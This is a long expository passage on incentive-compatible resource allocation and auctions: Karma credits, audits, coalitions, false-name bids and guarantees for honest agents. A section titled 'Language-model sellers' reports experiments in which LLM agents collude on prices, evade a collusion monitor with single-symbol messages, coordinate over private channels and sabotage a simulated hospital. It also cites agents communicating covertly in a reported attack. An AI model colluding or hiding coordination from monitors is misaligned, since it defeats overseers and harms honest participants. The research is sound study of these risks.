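A gives up 4 units in the first round, so it enters the second with a lower total and takes 2 more units from C. Because B is far ahead in the third round, A recovers most of what it gave up. C bears the entire loss, although C was honest and A did not collude with B.

Now suppose A has misjudged the others. Nobody else needs anything in the first round, and B, C and D each need 2 units in both the second and third rounds. A would get 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 units by reporting honestly, but only 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 if it asks for 0 in the first round. Asking for 0 therefore risks 8 units to gain 1.

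The proof of the 1.5 limit compares a run in which A is honest with one in which it sometimes asks for too little. In rounds when A asks for too little, it frees at most the units it would have received in the honest run. In rounds when A is honest, the rule favours whoever is behind, so the agents' combined gains over the honest run cannot grow. The agents that end up ahead therefore gain no more together, over all rounds, than A's total in the honest run.

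A also cannot be the only agent that gains. If A gets more units in some round than it did in the honest run, another agent B gets fewer. In the honest run, B received units that A wanted, so A's total was at least as high as B's. In the other run, A received units that B wanted, so A's total was no higher than B's. B has therefore gained at least as much as A. Twice A's gain is then at most A's honest total, so A can gain at most half of that total.

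The same reasoning shows why asking for too much doesn't help. If A receives x units that it cannot use, it is x units ahead in the operator's records. That lead cannot grow while A reports honestly, so A ends up with at most x extra units, and x of the units it received were useless.

Fikioris and two colleagues, who all co-wrote the Karma paper, show that the 1.5 limit is nearly exact. As the number of agents grows, an agent can multiply its total by a factor approaching √2, about 1.41, by asking for less than it needs. They also prove the 1.5 limit, with any guaranteed fraction α, for a closely related rule that compares agents' total allocations directly. Karma's credits can differ from those totals when α is above zero, because a donor earns nothing for a unit that nobody borrows. Vuppalapati and colleagues leave open the case of Karma with α above zero, so their theorems do not cover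 their own three-user example.

The limit is also looser in more general settings. If agents have different fair shares, an agent acting alone may gain up to a factor of 2. If agents share several resources, such as processors and memory, and every agent uses all of them, Fikioris and colleagues find that the limit for agent i becomes 1 + ρᵢ. Here ρᵢ measures how much the resources matter to that agent compared with the other agents, and it has no fixed maximum. If some agents use only some of the resources, asking for too much can also benefit an agent.

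### Selfish but not adversarial

Vuppalapati and colleagues assume that users will misreport to get more for themselves but not simply to hurt others. A compromised participant may violate this assumption, and some of Karma's results depend on it more than others do.

Honest reporting remains A's best choice for the current round whatever the others do, as long as they cannot see A's report first. Credits are fixed when the round begins, and together with the others' requests they set a cap on what A can get. A receives its request up to that cap. This holds even if the others lied in every earlier round, so Karma does not need the honest past that the definition of online strategy-proofness requires.

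The results on gains over many rounds also hold when other agents report maliciously, provided that their reports don't depend on what A does. The proofs hold the others' requests fixed but don't require them to be truthful. In the four-agent example, suppose C needs nothing in the second round but maliciously asks for 8 units. A can still gain at most a factor of 1.5 by asking for too little, and nothing by asking for too much.

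C's false request does make an honest A worse off, though. A and B each get 9 units over the three rounds, when they would have received 12 each if C had asked for nothing. Karma still equalises totals as far as the requests allow, but it counts C's 6 wasted units as if C had used them. Its efficiency guarantee is also defined in terms of requests, so when some requests are false, the operator can hand out every unit and still leave real needs unmet.

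Both limits on the gain from lying fail when others react to A's earlier reports. Suppose A and C share 8 units per round, and A can use all 8 every time. C needs no units, but it can see A's requests. C asks for nothing in the first round. If A asked for more than 4 units in that round, C asks for 8 in every later round. Otherwise, C never asks for anything. Over ten rounds, an honest A gets 8 units in the first round, 0 in the second, and 4 in each of the remaining eight, for a total of 40. If A asks for only 4 units in the first round, it gets 4 in that round and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 76, or 1.9 times as much. A doesn't have to predict anyone's real demand to get this gain.

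If the other n − 1 agents all behave like C, the gain approaches a factor of n over a long enough run. C could also make A gain from exaggerating, for example by backing off only if A asks for all 8 units in the first round when it needs just 4. A purely selfish C that needed nothing would have no reason to carry out such threats, so the assumption excludes them.

Compromised participants can also reduce uncertainty about the future, which is the main deterrent against asking for too little. A could hardly know in advance what an honest agent will request, but it might learn that an attacker will make C ask for 8 units in a particular round. The attacker could instead let A discover a false schedule and then depart from it, so that A suffers the loss from a wrong guess.

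### Audits, frozen prices and compensation

Repeated allocation is much easier when each agent reports only once. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, consider a planner who visits agents in turn, such as a charity distributing medical supplies. Before each agent reports its need, the planner announces how the allocation will depend on the report. One such rule, like max-min fairness, grants every request up to a cap, but the planner fixes the cap in advance. Honest reporting is optimal whatever budget remains, and therefore whatever the earlier agents reported. As with the learned task allocator of Dehghan and colleagues, an agent can receive less because earlier agents lied, but is unaffected by lies told after its turn.

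When agents take part in repeated rounds, the operator needs a method to offset what they could gain in later rounds by lying now. Research from 2025 and 2026 describes three such methods.

**Audits.** The statistical check of Yin and colleagues works only if all agents' values come from the same distribution. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) drops this requirement and replaces the check with audits. In each of T rounds, the operator gives one item to one of K agents. It can then pay for an audit that reveals the item's true value to the winner, but it can't take the item back, so it can punish the winner only in later rounds.

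To punish correctly, the operator needs to estimate how often each agent would win if it were truthful, and agents can distort those estimates through their reports. The mechanism therefore lets agents flag an estimate they believe is biased, and Dai and colleagues prove that flagging such estimates is in the agents' interest. The total value lost, compared with always choosing the agent that values the item most, grows at most in proportion to K² and does not increase with the number of rounds. The expected number of audits grows at most in proportion to K³ log T, so doubling the number of rounds adds a fixed number to this bound.

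This result describes a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs and the others' strategies, so it does not cover arbitrary behaviour. A compromised agent that overstates every value changes how often the honest agents win, and the threat of losing later rounds does not deter an agent that does not value them.

**Prices fixed within an epoch.** *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) allows payments but adds long-term limits, such as an energy budget for a computing cluster. The standard method attaches an internal price to each limit and adjusts that price after every round. Agents can then inflate or withhold their demand to change the next round's prices, even if the payment rule makes lying unprofitable in the current round.

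Their mechanism freezes these prices for a block of rounds, called an epoch. Within each round, a payment based on VCG removes the immediate gain from lying. Occasional randomised rounds make lying immediately harmful to the liar. Because agents discount the future, this harm outweighs what they could gain by influencing the next epoch's prices. In the simpler of two versions, with K agents and T rounds, agents misreport by at most about T^(−1/3), on a scale from 0 to 1, in all but about K × T^(2/3) rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, five agents and a million rounds would give errors of at most about 0.01 in all but about 50,000 rounds. In simulations, agents that learned by trial and error came to misreport under the standard method and to report almost truthfully under the new one.

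The guarantee is again an equilibrium result. While prices are frozen, the payment rule protects an honest agent's choice in the current round, but a compromised agent can still raise prices in the next epoch by inflating its demand. The more efficient version is more exposed because it sets prices by predicting future use from agents' behaviour, which it assumes is nearly truthful.

**Compensation for harm to others.** Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, design a rule whose guarantee does hold whatever the other agents do. In every round, each agent receives a job of random value, and a single server can process one job. Waiting jobs may expire. Each agent reports how many valuable jobs it has waiting. A job counts as valuable if its value is in the top 1/n of that agent's own distribution.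 The server then goes to a random agent among those that reported at least one valuable job.

For every pair of agents, the operator keeps an account of how much one agent's reports have reduced the service that the other can expect. No money is involved. If an agent's debt to any other agent exceeds a limit, the operator treats the indebted agent's reports as zero until the debt has fallen.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have a valuable job half the time, and jobs expire immediately if the server does not process them. Before A reports, B expects 3/8 of a job to be served in that round. If A claims a valuable job, B's expectation falls to 1/4 and A's debt rises by 1/8. If A claims none, B's expectation rises to 1/2 and A's debt falls by 1/8. An honest A claims a job half the time, so its debt averages out to zero and rarely reaches the limit. A compromised A that always claims a job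 soon reaches the limit. The operator then blocks about every other claim, so A competes for the server about as often as an honest agent would.

Lin and colleagues compare each agent's result with the value of its best T/n jobs, the most it could ideally get from an equal share of the server. An honest agent can expect at least 63 per cent of this value, or close to all of it if jobs can wait long enough, minus a total loss that grows roughly as √(nT). This holds even if all the other agents collude against it. The proof assumes that the agent's jobs arrive independently of the past and of the other agents' jobs. The operator also has to run pairs of short simulations to estimate how each report affects all later rounds.

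Lin and colleagues' rule protects an honest agent's payoff from arbitrary attacks, but they do not prove that honesty is optimal. An agent that knew how the others would behave might still earn more by misreporting. The audit and epoch designs give agents a reason to report well, but only if the others also follow the equilibrium.

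## Coalitions and false identities

Under a strategy-proof rule, no participant can gain by lying alone. If several others coordinate their reports, the truth is still the best report for a participant outside the coalition, provided that the coalition does not react to what that participant reports. But the participant might gain by joining the coalition, because strategy-proofness does not rule out gains from coordinated lies.

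### Bidding rings

Bidders who agree not to compete form a bidding ring. In the earlier second-price auction, where the block is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C, A pays 7 if everyone is honest. If B agrees to stay out, A pays 4 and gains 6 instead of 3. B would have lost anyway, so any payment from A of less than 3 leaves both better off. C's best bid is still 4, because C could win only by paying 10.

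Honest bidding is C's best choice as an outsider, but it earns C nothing, so C would do better inside the ring. If C also stays out of the bidding and there is no reserve price, A gets the block for free and can give C part of the extra 4 it saves.

The second-price rule also makes the ring easier to sustain. A still bids 10, so if B broke its promise and outbid A, it would pay 10 for a block it values at 7. In a first-price auction, A would have to lower its bid to 4 to benefit from the ring, and B could then bid 5, win and gain 2.

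Members of the ring can also gain by misreporting to each other. Suppose A and B agree to split the saving equally, and only B knows what it would have bid. If B claims that it would have bid 9, the saving appears to be 5 instead of 3, and B's half rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

### Group strategy-proofness

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a stronger condition, group strategy-proofness, which requires that no group can misreport in a way that leaves every member at least as well off as the truth would and makes at least one member better off. The second-price auction is not group strategy-proof, even without side payments, because B's absence helps A and leaves B no worse off. The first half of (k, t)-robustness is a similar requirement for groups of up to k players.

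VCG can fail more severely, since colluding bidders can sometimes reduce their payments to zero. In an example by Yokoo and colleagues, one bidder values the first of two items at 10, the second at 9 and the pair at 18. Another values them at 9, 10 and 18. If both report honestly, each gets its preferred item, pays 8 and gains 2. If each claims to want only its preferred item, they get the same items, pay nothing and gain 10 each.

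Neither bidder gains by lying alone. If only the first bidder lies, it still pays 8, while the second pays nothing. Each lie removes the other bidder's payment without changing the liar's own, so each bidder saves 8 if they agree to both lie.

Yokoo and colleagues also give an example of a group strategy-proof rule. The operator fixes a price in advance and sells the item at that price to a random bidder among those who report a higher value. No report can change the price, so one bidder can help another only by giving up its own chance to buy. The table compares a fixed price of 6 with the second-price auction, before any side payments.

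| Rule and behaviour | A's expected gain | Seller's revenue | Expected value of the block to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, all honest | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Second-price, B stays out | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Second-price, B and C stay out | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed price of 6 | 2 | 6 | 8.5 |

The fixed price earns less than a second-price auction with honest bidders, and half the time the block goes to B, who values it less than A does. It earns more than the second-price auction when there is a ring. But the operator has to choose the price without knowing the bidders' values, and a price above 10 would leave the block unsold.

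Side payments can still change behaviour under the fixed price. If B withdraws, A's expected gain rises from 2 to 4 and B gives up an expected gain of 0.5, so A could pay B 1 to withdraw. In this case the seller receives 6 either way.

Max-min fairness is group strategy-proof within a single round, without wasting capacity. Suppose a group lies and one member gets more usable units. Its demand was not fully met under honest reporting, so it was receiving the common level, which must have risen. Honest outsiders then get no less than before, so the group has no more units in total, and some other member must have fewer. That member could use every unit it received under honest reporting, so the lie makes it worse off. This argument does not extend to repeated rounds with credits, where a coalition under Karma may gain up to a factor of 2.

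### One bidder with two names

A participant that can open extra accounts can collude without a partner. Yokoo and colleagues call a bid under an extra identity a false-name bid and treat it as a restricted form of collusion. It is easier than ordinary collusion because another e-mail address costs very little and the bidder keeps the whole gain.

Suppose an operator sells two blocks through VCG. An honest bidder needs both and values the pair at 10, while an attacker values the pair at 6. If the attacker bids 6 under one name, the honest bidder wins, pays 6 and gains 4. If the attacker instead bids 8 for the first block under one name and 8 for the second under another, the two bids total 16, which exceeds the honest bidder's 10, so the attacker wins both blocks.

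VCG charges each name for the loss it causes the others, who here include the attacker's second name. Without the first name, the honest bidder would win and the others' reported value would total 10. With the first name present, that total is the 8 the attacker reported under the second name. The attacker therefore pays 10 − 8 = 2 for the first name and, by the same calculation, 2 for the second. In total, it pays 4 for a pair worth 6 to it.

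Bidding truthfully is still the honest bidder's best reply, because it could win only by bidding at least 16, and it would then pay 16 for blocks worth 10 to it. But it gains nothing, instead of the 4 it would have gained without the manipulation. The seller's revenue falls from 6 to 4, and the blocks go to someone who values them less.

Higher false bids reduce what the attacker pays. If each false name bids 10, both pay zero. A genuine bidder for a single block can deter the attacker. If somebody values the first block alone at 9, the false name that wins it must pay 9, and the attacker loses 3 overall.

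Two real bidders who each value one block at 3 could run the same attack. Each would bid 8, pay 2 and gain 1. An outsider who controlled two compromised agents could do it too.

Some false-name bids harm only the seller. Yokoo and colleagues describe a bidder who values each of two items at 7 and faces a rival who values the pair at 12. The bidder wins both items whether it uses one name or two, but it pays 12 under one name and 10 under two (5 for each item).

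In another version of the attack, the attacker abandons one of its identities after the auction. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example with two items, where one bidder offers 100 for the pair and another offers 40 for the first item. The attacker wants only the second item, which is worth 20 to it. It bids 100 for the first item under one name and 60 for the second under another. It wins both, owing 40 for the first and nothing for the second. It then abandons the first name without paying and keeps the second item for free.

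### Why VCG cannot simply be repaired

A rule is false-name-proof if reporting truthfully under a single identity is a dominant strategy even for participants who could use several. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for bundles can always choose the division with the highest total value. Their argument, which works with the numbers above, starts by supposing that some auction has both properties.

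1. One bidder values the pair at 10, and two other real bidders each value a different block at 8. The two must win, since 16 is more than 10. Either of them would also have to win with any value above 2, and a truthful bidder never pays more than its value. Neither can therefore be made to pay more than about 2, or it would understate its value.
2. Replace those two with a single bidder who values each block at 8 and the pair at 16. This bidder could imitate the two by using two names, so the auction cannot charge it more than about 4.
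3. Now suppose that this bidder really values each block at 3 and the pair at 6. The bidder with a value of 10 should win. But by claiming 8 for each block, the other bidder gets a pair worth 6 to it for about 4, so honest reporting is not its best choice.

Yokoo and colleagues show that VCG is still false-name-proof if each additional group of bidders adds less to the total value the more bidders are already present. This holds if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a bidder who wants an item at given prices still wants it when other items become more expensive. Identical units of computing time meet the condition if each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before, but blocks that are useful only as a pair do not.

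The condition must hold for bidders' reported values as well as their true values. Yokoo and colleagues point out that one bidder's irrational lie can make false names profitable for another. For example, suppose bidder D values each block at 5 and the pair at 10, while bidder E values each block at 3 and the pair at 6. If D is honest, E's best strategy is to report truthfully under one name. E would gain nothing by using two names to bid 8 for one block each, because each name would pay 5. If D is compromised and claims to want the blocks only as a pair, still at 10, each name pays 2 and E gains 2.

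### Rules that resist false names

The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Conitzer and Yokoo call this the Set mechanism. Extra names don't help a bidder, because only one name can win and the others can only raise the price it pays. In the example, if the attacker bids 8 under each name, the honest bidder wins the pair but pays 8 instead of 6.

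The Set mechanism performs badly when bidders want different items. With m items and m bidders who each value a different item at 10, it serves only one bidder and achieves 1/m of the maximum total value.

The Minimal Bundle mechanism often does better. It starts with the highest bidder and gives it only the items it needs. It then serves the next bidder whose items are still available, and so on. Each winner pays the highest bid by anyone else for a bundle that overlaps with its own. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate it with four items, A to D:

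| Bidder | Items wanted | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 100 | Wins, pays 70 |
| 2 | C and D | 80 | Wins, pays 70 |
| 3 | B and D | 70 | Loses |
| 4 | C | 60 | Loses |
| 5 | A | 50 | Loses |

If bidder 1 won A and B under separate names, it would pay 50 for A and 70 for B, a total of 120. Under one name it would pay 70, because the price of a combined bundle is the higher of its parts' prices. In the two-block attack, each false name would have to bid more than 10 to win and would then pay 10, so the attacker would spend 20 on a pair worth 6.

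*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes another auction, called LDS, that keeps honest bidding optimal when bidders can use false names. LDS does not guarantee an efficient division of the goods, but in the paper's simulations it achieved a higher total value than selling all the goods as one bundle.

Whether to adopt such a rule depends on whom the operator wants to protect. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) argues that VCG is often the better choice for an auctioneer who cares about total value. It proves that if the extra value from combining items is bounded, VCG still achieves a constant fraction of the best possible total despite false names. This guarantee does not protect individual bidders. In the two-block attack, the honest bidder lost its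 entire gain even though the attacker's value was 60 per cent of the best possible total.

False names also undermine max-min fairness, despite its resistance to coalitions. In the earlier example with 12 units, A wants 10 but gets 6, while B and C get the 4 and 2 they need. If A splits into two names that each ask for 5, the common level falls to 10/3, so A gets about 6.7 units and B gets about 3.3. B cannot improve its share by changing its request, but it can get its 4 units back by splitting into two names that each ask for 2. When participants can create identities freely, a truthful request under one name may no longer be the best strategy.

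Conitzer and Yokoo report even worse results for voting. A majority vote between two options is strategy-proof, but an agent with enough names can decide the result. If agents can vote under as many names as they like, the best false-name-proof rule is essentially to choose an option when everyone votes for it and otherwise flip a coin. One opponent can then reduce the chances of an option with 100 supporters to 50 per cent.

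### Making extra identities expensive or risky

Voting rules can do better if each extra identity has a cost. Under majority voting, one more vote can turn a tie into a win, raising an option's chance from 50 to 100 per cent. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that starts at 50 per cent for a tie and adds one percentage point for each vote of lead, so an option is certain to win only when it leads by at least 50. If winning is worth 1 to an agent, an extra vote gains it at most 0.01, so any cost per identity above 0.01 deters it from adding one. However, an option 25 votes ahead still loses a quarter of the time.

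In the two-block auction, the attacker can get a pair worth 6 for nothing by bidding 10 under each name. This is unprofitable only if the second identity costs more than 6.

The operator can also check identities after the bids are in. An agent with several names can prove its identity for only one of them, because reusing identification would expose the attack. If the operator checks both winners in the two-block auction, the attacker must abandon one name. The operator then removes that name's bid and reruns the auction, and the attacker's remaining bid of 8 loses to the honest bid of 10.

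Conitzer and Yokoo state the minimum checking needed. The operator must check at least two identities in every set of reports that one agent could have submitted profitably. This often leaves most participants unchecked. But identity checks do not stop a coalition from making the same attack, because two real agents who each bid 8 for one block can both prove who they are.

### Language-model sellers

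In these examples, coalitions form because their members calculate that they will gain. Experiments with language models examine whether agents coordinate without explicit instructions, and how messages between them affect their coordination.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents. Each lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer could bid for one lot and a seller could ask a price for one. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the average of their two prices. The competitive price was 90.

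An honest buyer has less protection in this market than in a second-price auction, because its own bid affects what it pays. Its best bid therefore depends on what the sellers ask, so sellers who collude can change both that bid and the buyer's payoff.

In the main experiments, the sellers used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Some could send one message per round to all the other sellers, but were not prompted to use it to collude. In one variation, the instructions included a warning that a monitor would read the sellers' messages and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. In another, the company's chief executive told the sellers in a message that they would be decommissioned if they did not maintain healthy profit margins.

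| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 | 612.82 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 | 450.60 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 | 364.69 |
| Messages and profit pressure | 96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 | 377.81 |
| Messages, oversight and profit pressure | 96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 | 449.89 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can communicate. Sellers' asking prices became higher and more alike, and a language-model evaluator found more signs of coordination in their reasoning. The evidence from completed trades is weaker. With ten sessions per condition, the price intervals with and without messages overlap. Sellers who could exchange messages also earned less on average, though those intervals overlap too. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests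 very roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers with messages seem to have held out for high prices and sold less as a result.

Oversight lowered prices. When the monitor gave the sellers' messages its highest collusion score, it limited all later messages to five characters. Some sellers then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, apparently to keep coordinating their prices.

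Profit pressure had the largest effect on prices, and oversight hardly reduced it. However, each seller had been told to protect its margins, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that each might have raised its price independently. The effect therefore does not show that the pressure produced a stronger coalition.

The choice of model may also matter. In a separate comparison, the average price was 91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and 89.37 with a mixture, though the intervals around these averages also overlap.

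### Private channels in cooperative teams

Market sellers have an obvious reason to collude, but *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose instructions told them to cooperate. In one of three simulated workplaces, agents act for software engineers with different skills and time available. They discuss who should take which task, then each chooses one. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks chosen and falls with their cost and duplicated work.

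Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared the results with those from runs where everyone used a public one. In the "unprompted" condition, the pair received no instruction to collude. In the "prompted" condition, they were instructed to maximise their combined reward.

The audit assessed actions by calculating each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage was the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. The audit also had GPT-5.4 rate the messages from 0 to 5 for evidence of collusion.

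| Change compared with no private channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

In the unprompted condition, the advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence that a private channel leads to collusive actions, because random variation alone would raise the advantage in about half of the models. The average increase across all 19 was 0.31, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The message score rose by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the channel had a clearer effect on what agents wrote than on what they did.

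Individual models may behave differently. Nakamura and colleagues ran 50 paired tests with GPT-4.1 mini and found that advantage increased by an average of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its earlier result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory. Their design cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more opportunity to communicate.

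Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated hospital to test agents closer to the theory's compromised participants. They told a coalition to reduce the whole system's reward, even at its own expense. When the coalition included the agent that distributes shared supplies, overall regret rose from 0.04–0.09 in the benign case to 0.16–0.30, on a normalised scale. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to cause harm. With one model, Kimi K2, regret was 0.07 under their sabotage.

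In these experiments, Nakamura and colleagues created the private channels and knew who was using them. In a deployed system, agents that the operator assumes are isolated may still communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported this in August 2026 after investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims before others relied on them, and both significantly reduced collusion. Checking claims can work even when the operator has not found the channel. In the simulated meetings, several agents repeated the false claim that a colleague was away all week, and the more agents repeated it, the more agents came to believe it. An operator who checks the colleague's calendar can reject the claim without knowing who coordinated it.

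## What honest participants lose when others manipulate

Most of the attacks on strategy-proof rules in the earlier sections lowered the honest participant's payoff but did not change that participant's best report. The rule determines how far the payoff can fall and what the attacker must give up to lower it.

### What a lie costs the victim and the liar

In the second-price auction discussed earlier, a block is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. A and B bid honestly, and C is compromised.

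| C's bid | Result | A's gain | C's gain | Value of the block to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | A wins and pays 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | A wins and pays 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | C wins and pays 10 | 0 | −6 | 4 |

A's honest bid of 10 is a best response in every row. When C bids 9, A pays the operator 2 more, and C pays nothing. When C bids 12, C wins the block despite valuing it least. C loses 6, and A misses out on a gain of 3.

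In this auction, an attacker that takes the block from A always loses at least as much as A does. A loses 3, because it valued the block at 10 and would have paid 7, the highest honest bid among its rivals. The attacker has to pay A's bid of 10 for a block that is worth at most 7 to it, so it loses at least 3. B would lose the least, exactly 3, because it values the block at 7.

Raising A's price costs the attacker nothing if it doesn't win, but it has to know how high it can bid without winning. Suppose C knows only that B will bid 7 and that A's value is equally likely to be anything from 7 to 10. If C bids 9, A's expected gain falls from 1.5 to about 0.17. But C wins two times out of three and then pays 8 on average for a block worth 4 to it. Its expected loss is about 2.67, twice the harm it does to A. C avoids this risk if it can see A's bid first, as the dishonest auctioneer could in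 the earlier example.

A price does not deter an attacker who has hijacked C and is spending its owner's money, but a spending limit eventually ends the attack. If C's account holds 30 and the three agents compete for a new block every day, C can take the block from A only three times.

Max-min fairness has no such limit. In the earlier example, honest requests give A 6 of the 12 units, B 4 and C 2. If C asks for 4, each agent gets 4. A loses 2 units, which C wastes. C still gets the 2 units it needs, so it can repeat the lie in every round without losing anything.

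The harm does have a floor. Because max-min fairness never leaves a truthful agent worse off than an equal split, A always gets at least 4 units, and B, which needs only 4, loses nothing. The largest users bear all the harm, and each can lose only what it was getting above an equal share. (An attacker with false names can push the floor down by adding to the number of agents.)

Payments can therefore make sabotage expensive, while free sharing may not. With credits such as Karma's, C must spend credits to get extra units, but it loses nothing by spending them if it needs nothing later. A fixed budget of credits can still limit the damage, because C can spend each credit only once.

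### A guaranteed share of the ideal

*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) uses this limit to protect research groups that share equipment such as a telescope. Only one group can use it at a time. In each of T rounds, every group has a new random demand, which specifies how many consecutive rounds it needs and how much each round is worth to it. A group's demands are independent of its past demands and of other groups' demands. A demand that isn't met immediately is lost, and using the telescope for only part of the time needed is worth nothing.

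Without money, the operator has no common scale for comparing the agents' values, so Banerjee and colleagues measure each agent against its own best case. Each agent has a fair share α of the telescope, and the shares add up to 1. An agent's ideal utility is the highest average value per round it could get if it had no competitors but could hold the telescope for at most a fraction α of the time. Suppose an agent's demands last one round, their values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and α is 1/10. With no competitors, it would use the telescope only for values above 9, which occur in one round out of ten. Those values average 9.5, so its ideal utility is 0.95.

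Taking turns would be immune, in the earlier sense that nobody's deviation can harm the others, but it gives poor results. If ten agents each need the telescope in a random tenth of the rounds, each agent needs it on only a tenth of its turns and so gets a tenth of its ideal utility.

In Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism, each agent starts with αT credits that can only be used to bid. Whenever the telescope is free, agents state how many rounds they want it for and bid credits per round. The highest bidder wins, pays its bid for every round, and can't be interrupted. An agent that requests more than one round must bid at least a reserve price r.

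An agent can then protect itself with a simple strategy. It works out which demands it would meet if it had no competitors and could use only its fair share. It bids exactly r per round for those demands and nothing for the rest, until it runs out of credits.

With a reserve of 2, this guarantees the agent about half of its ideal utility whatever the others do. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and ten agents with 100 credits each, and A needs the telescope in a random tenth of the rounds, one round at a time, so its ideal is 100 rounds of use. The other nine agents have 900 credits and must bid at least 2 to keep A out of a round, so they can block at most 450 rounds. A needs the telescope in about 55 of the remaining 550, and its 100 credits pay for 50 of them at 2 credits each.

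In general, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the agent gets at least a fraction of its ideal utility equal to the smaller of 1/r and 1 − 1/r, minus a total loss that grows roughly as √T. If r were 4, A could pay for only a quarter of the rounds it wants. If r were 1.25, a group holding nearly all the credits could block four fifths of the rounds. The two limits are equal at r = 2.

The proof relies on the other agents not knowing A's demand when they bid. They may time their bids however they like, but they can't predict from A's past when it will next need the telescope. If they could see A's demand first, they could outbid it in exactly the 100 rounds when it needs the telescope, for little more than 200 credits, and A would get nothing.

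The reserve is necessary because bookings can be long. Without it, the other agents could bid 1 credit per round for long bookings and hold the telescope for about 900 of the 1,000 rounds, leaving A with little more than a tenth of its ideal. But if every request is for several rounds, a reserve of 2 means the agents have only enough credits to use the telescope half the time.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that no mechanism without money can guarantee every agent more than half of its ideal utility once there are many agents and demands can last many rounds. In their example, each agent occasionally needs the telescope for k rounds, just often enough that it would use exactly its fair share if it had no competitors. While one agent is using the telescope, the others' demands expire, so after each use it stands idle for about k rounds on average before anyone needs it again. With k =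 10 and many agents, the telescope is in use about 51 per cent of the time. The agents' total value is then about half the sum of their ideal utilities, so at least one of them gets no more than about half of its own. An honest agent can therefore fall well short of its ideal utility even when all the others are honest.

### Random bids

That limit applies to long demands. In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) raise the guarantee to 2 − √2, or about 59 per cent, for the simpler case in which every demand lasts one round. Agents again bid credits in a first-price auction, but without a reserve price.

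Even in this case, a fixed bid can't secure A more than half of the rounds it wants. If A always bids 2 or more, its credits pay for at most half of those rounds. If it bids less than 2, the others can bid slightly more than A and block it for more than half of the rounds.

In Lin and colleagues' strategy, the agent bids only when its value is in the top fraction α of its distribution, and it draws each bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41). The table shows what happens when the other agents hold nearly all the credits and bid the same amount every round until they run out.

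| The others' bid | Share of rounds their credits last | A's chance of winning while they last | Share of its requests A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| 1.5 | 66.7% | 37.9% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 50% | 17.2% | 58.6% |

If the others bid b, where b is between 1 and 2.41, they run out of credits after a fraction 1/b of the rounds. Until then, A loses a request with probability b/2.41, and afterwards it always wins. It therefore loses (1/b) × (b/2.41), or 41 per cent, of its requests whatever b is, so the others gain nothing by changing their bid.

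With a wider range of bids, A would win more often but would use up its credits. With a range of 0 to 2.41, A spends 1 credit per request on average when the others bid 1, which is exactly what it can afford. With a range of 0 to 3, it would win two thirds of its requests but spend 1.33 credits per request on average. It would run out after about three quarters of the rounds and win only half of its requests overall. The full proof covers opponents who change their bids over time.

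The 59 per cent guarantee is close to the best possible. Lin and colleagues show that an agent with a small fair share can't secure more than 60 per cent if it draws its bids from the same distribution every time, or more than about 63 per cent with any strategy. The compensation rule of Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, described earlier, reaches about 63 per cent, but its operator has to estimate how each report will affect later rounds.

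Agents do better when nobody is trying to harm them. Lin and colleagues ran simulations with up to 30 agents and 100,000 rounds. When all the agents used random bids, they came close to the most that any allocation could give each of them, which is 65 per cent of the ideal with ten agents. Agents that all used a fixed bid of 2 got about half.

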